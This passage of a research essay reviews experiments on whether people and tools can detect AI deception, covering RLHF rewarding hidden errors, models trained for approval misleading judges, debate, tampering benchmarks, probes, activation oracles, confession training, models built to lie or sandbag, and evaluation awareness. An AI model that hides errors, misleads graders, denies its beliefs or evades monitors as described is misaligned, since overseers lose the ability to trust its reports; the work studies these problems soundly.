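An earlier, more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later reexamined the transcripts. On general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. People were most accurate on these questions when they didn't consult the model at all. This may be partly because people talk longer about harder questions, but it also fits a simple strategy of answering the question themselves if they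 know the answer and otherwise trusting the model.

Suppose a person knows 30 per cent of the answers, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of question. With this strategy the person scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79 per cent, and beats the model by nine points. If the model improves to 98 per cent, the advantage shrinks to 0.6 points. In neither case does the person catch a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer, which the vault's owner needs to do.

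Recchia and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided. A longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes it fully. They recruited 192 people online, gave each of them four questions and let them talk to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer.

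| | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. It did help in the cases where the model had been wrong, although the researchers found this in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. The same participants' probability estimates were less accurate than the other group's, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329. (The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities fall from what turns out to be true, so lower is better.)

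This experiment also shows that people can catch a model's mistakes by cross-examining it, at least when the model contradicts itself. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 12, the person was lucky, misread the choices, already knew the answer or broke the rules. In the other 40, about one in five of the 192, people drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from its replies.

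### What feedback rewards when people see only part of what happened

Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to win over the participants. But chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF rewards when people see only part of what the system did.

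Let *s* be everything that happened, *G*(*s*) its real value to the person, and *o*(*s*) the part they saw. Many histories could look the same to them. They weigh each possible history *s′* by how likely they think it is, *B*(*s′* | *o*(*s*)), and judge by the average:

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s′* | *o*(*s*)) *G*(*s′*).

Training on their preferences then favours the behaviour with the highest average *G*_obs (how good things look) rather than the highest average *G*.

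In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second program. The person sees only a log of messages. The result is worth 11 points if both installations succeed, 1 if the assistant stops after the driver, and −4 if the second installation fails. The assistant can also add a command that hides error messages. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the person would rather know about it.

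Suppose the second installation works half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the person thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or that it hid a failure. They therefore estimate the value of the outcome as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A failure they can see is worth −4, so hiding one raises their estimate by two points even though it lowers the actual value by one point, to −5.

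| What the assistant does after installing the driver | Real average value | How it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the second program and shows any error | **3.5** | 3.5 |
| Tries the second program and hides any error | 3.0 | **4.5** |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on this person's feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. It would teach the assistant to show errors only if the person were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

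Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the person is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after the driver, but the person rates stopping there at −4.4 when it is really worth 1. Trying the installation and showing the error is worth −2.5, and the person rates it correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt whose only benefit is to show that the assistant is hiding nothing.

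Lang and colleagues prove that something like this must happen whenever training selects a suboptimal behaviour over an optimal one, provided that what happens fully determines what the person sees. The selected behaviour makes people overrate the results more than the optimal one would, gives up real value so that they underrate the results less, or does both. Like the theorem about learnable mistakes, this applies to a system that does as well as possible by its evaluator's standards.

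Training can sometimes correct for the missing information if the developers know exactly what the person would believe after seeing each log. This worked in three of the four cases that Lang and colleagues simulated, but not in the case in the table. There, a successful installation looks the same with or without the command that hides errors, so developers can't tell from the person's choices whether that person values the two differently. The researchers also suggest letting people question the system about what they didn't see, which would help only if the system answered honestly.

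### The 2024 experiment on training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in real judges. They trained small language models to answer two-choice questions about long stories and to write computer programs. An automatic score stood in for human approval during training. For stories, the score came from a model trained on people's ratings, either of this kind of answer or of general chatbot responses. For programs, the score depended on passing the two easiest tests, because the researchers had noticed that people tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

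The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Judges earned more when they were right, and didn't know whether the model produced an output before or after the training.

| | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before training | After training |
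|---|---|---|
| Stories, scored on ratings of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, scored on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The judges put in at least as much effort, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained models made up more convincing evidence from the stories and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judge wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead, judges accepted far fewer of the models' mistakes.

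The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or perhaps 3,700 words, which is far more than most people can read in the three minutes allowed. The experiment therefore tested judges who were short of time. Wen and colleagues suggest repeating it with more and less capable judges.

Other researchers often cited the study as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the story training was far from ordinary. The program cut off each story so early that, for 86 to 88 per cent of the questions, the model being trained didn't have enough information to find the right answer. The scoring model was not given the story, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it.

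Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general chatbot ratings and reproduced the original pattern, in which the score rose and accuracy fell slightly. The trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training.

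Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model and the new instructions with the stories still cut short. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the score rose. They attribute the whole original effect to the missing text. Their test doesn't quite support that, because the effect disappeared before they restored the text, but it does show that the original result was fragile.

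Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the scoring were deliberate, because real judges also lack the time to read long documents. Many do lack the time, but the paper hadn't mentioned that the scoring model couldn't see the story, and it had presented the training as standard practice.

The criticism does not undermine all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, the story training scored on ratings of the same task, or the training on programs, where the code cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions. They also agree that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Whatever went wrong in training, human judges accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training would have this effect, or one as large.

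The cut-off stories also limit what the experiment can show about dishonesty. A model that has seen only the start of a story usually doesn't know the answer to a question about the rest. Judges who accepted its invented evidence failed to spot a wrong answer, but the model probably wasn't concealing the right one.

### One AI adviser or two AI debaters

In the preliminary experiment, reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. In a debate, the two sides can also respond to each other over several rounds. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who must argue for a randomly chosen answer and is therefore wrong half the time.

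*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with a single adviser on factual claims about COVID-19, using judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views of the disease. Judges were more accurate after a debate, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The single adviser tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. The accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent when the adviser disagreed with their initial beliefs.

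Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger experiment with 507 people and a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They chose subjects in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote a true and a false statement about each of 100 details. Each judge saw one pair of statements, chose the one they thought was true, and chose again after a debate or a conversation with a single adviser. The researchers asked some judges about a different detail of the same subject the second time, to test whether what they had learned carried over.

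| What judges experienced | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | **57.6%** |
| A debate, then a question about a related detail | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with groups voting by confidence | 45.8% | **65.3%** |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant improvements. The single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates. The 28 per cent of judges who were at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for all judges. Voting worked better than group discussion, which was tested in another part of the experiment, where judges were 63.0 per cent accurate before discussing the debate in small groups and 62.2 per cent accurate afterwards.

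The gain from debate alone is less impressive than it looks, because the judges in that group began well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the improvement may just be a recovery from an unlucky start. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, which is too few for 57.6 per cent to be clearly better than guessing. The voting result is stronger evidence, but it includes some of the same judges.

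Help seems to have made people's judgments more accurate when it gave them a reason to doubt a wrong answer, such as an opponent's case or a contradiction they had drawn out themselves. When people saw only one side's case, or searched the web and found nothing against the answer, they tended to become more confident but not more accurate. This pattern appears across studies that differed in many other ways, and no single experiment has tested it directly.

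Judges can also easily do better than an adviser that is wrong half the time. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, the model gave its own preferred answer and was right three times in four. They knew of no published method that had helped human judges do better than they would with a leading model that gives its preferred answer. Carro and colleagues' results don't change this. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, chose the true statement about 85 per cent of the time before seeing any debate. A person who trusted its answers would have done far better than the people who judged debates. The vault's owner can't rely on this approach, because the owner doesn't know whether the system's answers are honest.

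Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were simple in structure and that no subject experts had checked the statements. The researchers also assigned the debaters the statements to argue for. A system trying to deceive its owner could instead choose the falsehoods that people find easiest to believe, so the results show how judges perform on average, not how they would perform against such a system.

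The debates come closest of these experiments to testing whether people can spot a statement the model knows is false, because Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew many of the true answers it had to argue against. But the researchers didn't report how often it knew them, and they asked judges which statement was true, not what the debater believed. Both debaters were the same model playing different parts, so a judge's correct choice doesn't show how training has shaped a model's honesty. To test whether people can tell an honest reporter from a human simulator, researchers would have to build one of each, let people question both, and compare the verdicts with what the researchers knew about how each reporter worked.

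## Tests on AI models whose hidden knowledge is already known to the testers

In the vault example, nobody knows what really happened, so nobody can check a reporter's answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the facts themselves. They write the program that steals the diamond, or train a model to keep a particular secret, and withhold the answer from the method they are testing. They can then check the method's output against their own records instead of judging whether it sounds convincing.

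### A diamond in a computer program

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a software version of the vault. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of short Python programs in which the vault is a list that initially contains an object called "Diamond". A protector takes between one and four actions, and a robber takes between three and five. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two checks so that they always give the expected result, so all three measurements are still positive after the robber takes the diamond.

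A small language model learns to predict the measurements from the code. The method being tested has to turn this predictor into a classifier that reports whether the diamond is there. It can learn from 5,000 trusted programs, built from 29 simple kinds of action that never produce false measurements. It also gets 20,000 untrusted programs, which can use another 76 kinds of action. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, the diamond is gone but every measurement indicates that it is still there, and the method gets no labels identifying these programs.

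This is a small-scale version of ARC's baseline problem. "The diamond is there" and "all the measurements will be positive" fit every trusted program equally well, so a classifier could learn either.

Roger and colleagues made three more datasets. The first contains stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive the auditor, the second contains texts edited according to a list of conditions, and the third contains computer functions that may pass their tests and still be wrong. They scored each method by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen genuine success above a randomly chosen faked one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

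One of their better methods uses examples of failed tampering. If one measurement shows a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered, so they trained a probe to tell these cases from the trusted ones. They hoped it would also recognise tampering that fooled every measurement. It did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. On the computer functions, no method closed much of the gap between simple training and a probe trained on the true answers. The paper is inconsistent about the diamond programs. According to its text, no method came close to that probe, but according to its summary table, four did. In both, four methods beat the simple ones.

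The probe depends on covert tampering resembling visible tampering, which ARC thought might hold in practice. But the researchers wrote these attacks by hand and used the same templates for the botched and successful ones. A brittle plan of the kind ARC described would leave no botched versions for the probe to learn from.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In the diamond programs, researchers can't be sure that the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, started with models that could be taught the right answers and trained them to give wrong ones in certain contexts. They made 96 "quirky" models by training each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic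 mistake when it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so it approves 45 + 22 = 77 and rejects 45 + 22 = 67.

The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activity, using only Alice's questions. A probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. These are the same for Alice but different for Bob, so testing a probe on Bob's questions shows which one it learned.

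Probes that read the middle layers of a network usually followed the truth. In later layers, closer to the output, they sometimes followed whatever the model was going to say. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tried them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The share recovered is

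(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and the ceiling from one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. The AUROC figures were 0.79 for the best probe, 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling, which gives about 75 per cent.

This is evidence against the idea that an honest reporter and a dishonest one are equally likely whenever they fit the training data equally well. Here, the honest reading was easier to find, at least in the middle of the network. The researchers chose a layer using a rule that relied only on Alice's data, as an owner would have to, but they proposed the rule after seeing that middle layers generalised better.

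The result may depend on how lightly the testers altered the models. They adjusted a small set of added weights. When they retrained whole networks instead, the best method recovered 69 per cent of the gap rather than 76 (averaged over all but the largest model). Varying the wording of the questions also hurt some methods badly. In one model, a method that looks for consistent answers to a statement and its negation recovered 67 per cent of the gap with fixed wording and none of it with mixed wording.

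Bob also differs from a human simulator, which needs a model of what a person would conclude from the evidence. Bob just follows a short rule about first digits. The probes only had to find "true" or "false" in networks that had learned from human writing, so there was little need to translate between the networks' concepts and human ones.

### Flagging answers produced for unusual reasons

An owner may not need to know what the predictor knows if they can tell that it reached its answer in an unusual way. The predictor normally forecasts that the screen will show a diamond because the diamond is in the room, but during a covert theft it forecasts the same picture because someone has hacked the camera. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano described in 2022, learns what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted cases and flags outputs that the model produces in a different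 way. ARC wanted to examine the reasons behind an answer, and this is a practical way to do so.

Mallen and colleagues tried a simple form of this on the quirky models. For each question they collected the probes' readings from every layer into one list of numbers, *x*. They worked out the average list, μ, for Alice's easy questions, and how the readings varied together, Σ. The anomaly score for a new question is its distance from that average, adjusted for normal variation:

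√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

Although the detector was trained on none of Bob's questions, it distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. It did so almost perfectly on most of the datasets where the model answered Alice and Bob differently.

The detectors may have been reacting partly to the names Alice and Bob. On three datasets where the model behaved much the same for both, detectors built on the supervised probes still had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.90, although there was little dishonesty to find. An owner would also have to decide how unusual an answer must be before rejecting it, and AUROC does not depend on that choice. A strict threshold would reject many honest answers to hard questions, because they differ from honest answers to easy ones.

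The method has done less well since. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of internal reading and scoring rule. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They think the technique may be useful when the stakes are low, but that higher-stakes uses would need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. The owner of the vault cannot find out whether their system resembles the tasks on which a detector worked.

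### Asking a second model about the first

A probe answers one fixed question. Several groups have tried to build something closer to ARC's reporter, which takes in a model's internal activity and answers whatever people ask.

Many of these tests use a game. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a "Taboo" model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word both by asking the model carefully designed questions and by inspecting its internal activity.

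Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to read activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They take an activation *v* from the model under investigation and add it to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder in the question:

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

The scaling makes the added part as large as the oracle's own activation. The oracles learned from about a million training examples to describe a model's hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and guess the words before or after a passage. None of the activations in these examples came from a model with a planted secret.

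The researchers then gave the oracles activations from models that were keeping a secret. On 20 Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model obeyed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, getting the model to continue a message that began "The secret is" did better than the oracle.

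An increase from 4 to 21 per cent is impressive for a tool that had never seen such a model, but an owner would still get the wrong word about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when they have little evidence, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. The testers could tell which answers were correct because they had chosen the words themselves.

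An oracle can also succeed without reading any hidden knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that. Like the human simulator, it is then relying on evidence anyone could read. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Oracles for the open models recovered about 14 per cent of the facts, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35 per cent.

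Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction and uses no human labels, so the models have no overseer to imitate. But nothing directly rewards the descriptions for being true or readable, and they could carry information in a private code, like the notepad in Demski's test. The descriptions nevertheless read as plausible accounts and became more informative during training. AI agents with access to them were also better than agents without them at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

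### Training a model to confess

It would be simpler if the model reported its own misconduct. In confession training, a model does a task, then answers a separate question about whether it broke any rules, and is rewarded for answering honestly. The related *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, on the theory that the persona can draw directly on the model's internal states.

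Li and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a planted-secret test of this idea. They trained GPT-4.1 to admit to wrong factual answers, and it then also admitted to secret objectives. The training labels were reliable because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. Confessions about long and complicated tasks are harder to label reliably, because a grader has to work out what the model did and can miss things.

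In a forum discussion of confession training, one participant argued that the method reintroduces the whole problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because a model that simulates the grader is rewarded even when the grader is mistaken. On this view, confession training can work only if the model already leans towards honesty when it begins. It might, since developers train models to behave well in general. But ordinary training gives models little practice at reporting on their own internal workings, while the first thing they mainly learn is to predict what a person would write next.

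Someone else replied that the model doesn't know exactly how it is being graded. An honest model can ignore the grader, but a model that simulates the grader has to guess and can guess wrong. If the tasks and graders are varied enough, honesty might be the safer policy.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two disagree. Suppose a model cheats in 100 tasks, and the grader notices the cheating in 80 but marks a confession as false in the other 20. An honest model scores 80. If the grader misses cheating only in very long outputs, a simulator can learn the pattern and score 100. If the misses are random, the simulator can do no better than confess every time, so it also scores 80. The argument therefore depends on whether the grader's mistakes are predictable, which is also the condition in Friedl and colleagues' theorem about training labels. The reply seems right for careless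 mistakes but is much less convincing for faults that no grader understands, because every grader misses the same ones.

Researchers could test this by planting a kind of misconduct that the grader always misses, training the model to confess under that grader, and checking whether it still admits to what it did.

### Thirteen models built to lie

All these tests assume that the model knows the secret it is supposed to be hiding. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that this is usually true. They define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green might be lying, but it might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the phrase as a reflex. They examined seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that most of them held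 the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

One of the older models, from the same collection that Karvonen and colleagues used to test their oracles, was meant to believe that its user was a woman. On new tasks where the user's sex mattered, it assumed the user was a man 23 per cent of the time. If a lie detector fails on such a model, the model may not have been lying.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 replacement models from two open models by Alibaba. Some invent academic citations, some deliberately do badly at maths questions in English, and some believe that the user is male or female. All of them deny this when asked. One model, when asked to translate a sentence into French, reasons that the user is a woman and chooses feminine endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it decides in its written reasoning to deny knowing, and answers that it has no information about it.

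The researchers removed training examples in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. The models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60 per cent of cases for the older base model and 78 per cent for the newer one, and the models that underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94 per cent of new problems. (A perfectly consistent model wouldn't score 100 per cent, since some of these tasks have good answers that don't use the belief.)

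They then compared four lie detectors:

- A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's answer and its written reasoning.
- The "Apollo" probe reads internal activity while the model gives its answer.
- The "Did-You-Lie" probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the internal activity at its yes or no.
- The last detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans each way.

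The researchers first tested the four detectors on models prompted to lie about trivia. Across 31 open models, all four tended to work better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, the three detectors that don't use the model's reasoning did much worse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
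|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's two results on trained lies are consistent because they measure different things. The probe still gave a lie a higher score than an honest answer three times in four. But the cut-off for flagging lies was in the wrong place, because the researchers had set it on ordinary text, as a model's owner would have to. A better cut-off would help, but finding one requires known lies from the same model.

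The cut-off for flagging an answer as a lie is generally hard to set correctly. An earlier study reported that this kind of probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and after they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2 per cent.

A score of 0.65 means that if the Did-You-Lie probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, it catches 31 per cent of lies. Among 1,000 answers that include ten lies, it would flag about three of the lies and ten honest answers. These flags can help an owner decide where to look first, but they are far from enough to conclude that a model is hiding nothing.

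The judge that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, by far the best result. The score is partly due to how the researchers made the models, because they kept only examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning. They conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, although detectors may still be useful alongside other auditing tools.

### When the model suspects a test

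The best detector in that comparison depends on models writing down their reasoning, which newer models do less reliably. Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

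This makes tools that read internal activity more important. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. According to Lindsey, the company already monitors its deployed models using tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The experiments are consistent with this assessment, since a tool that finds a planted word one time in five can give an investigator a lead to check by other means but can't justify a decision to trust a model.

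Testers also have to consider whether a model knows it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated, or that it acted differently as a result. But if almost every test raises the suspicion, testers have almost no behaviour from an unsuspecting model to compare with.

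Testers can't rely on a model to say when it believes it is being evaluated. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed this and didn't say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Whether planted facts expose a dishonest model depends on the kind of dishonesty. A model that confesses only when it suspects it is being tested could pass and then hide things in use. A human simulator gives the answer a person would believe whether or not it is being tested, so planted facts that fool the person would expose it.

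### How far success on planted secrets reaches

Recovering planted secrets shows only that a method works on deceptions that testers can build. Failures are more informative, because the planted secrets so far are short and easy to put into words. If the model really knew the secret and a detector missed it, the detector is unlikely to do better on something subtler.

Cooney and colleagues point out that the limit comes partly from the method itself. To show that a model is lying, testers must first show that it believes something else, which is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore confirm only lies that are detectable in at least some setting. ARC's human operator faced the same limit with the camera's flaws.

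The tests would be more informative if one team built the lying models and another tried to catch them without knowing how they were made. AISI's researchers recommend such contests, with the first team also training its models to evade the detectors. None of the 13 models was trained to do this. If a detector still worked after several rounds against people trying hard to beat it, its success would depend much less on the habits of one group of testers.

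The tests also need lies with more varied origins. The 13 models learned by imitating versions of themselves that had followed written instructions to deceive, so they may still resemble a model that is following a prompt. Lies that arose by accident during ordinary training could look quite different inside the network. Testers could reward a model for pleasing a judge who has a known blind spot, without telling it to deceive anyone. If the model learned to exploit the blind spot, it would be much closer to a human simulator, and the testers would still know the truth.

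Testing more secrets that are single words, however varied, would not show whether a reporter can translate a predictor's concepts into human ones, which ARC expected to be the main difficulty. To test that, researchers need a predictor whose concepts differ from people's in a world where they can still look up the facts. A simulated world such as the Game of Life might work. Testers could train a predictor on the coarse view that the world's imaginary inhabitants have, ask a reporter about objects the inhabitants can't see clearly, and check the reporter's answers against the individual cells.
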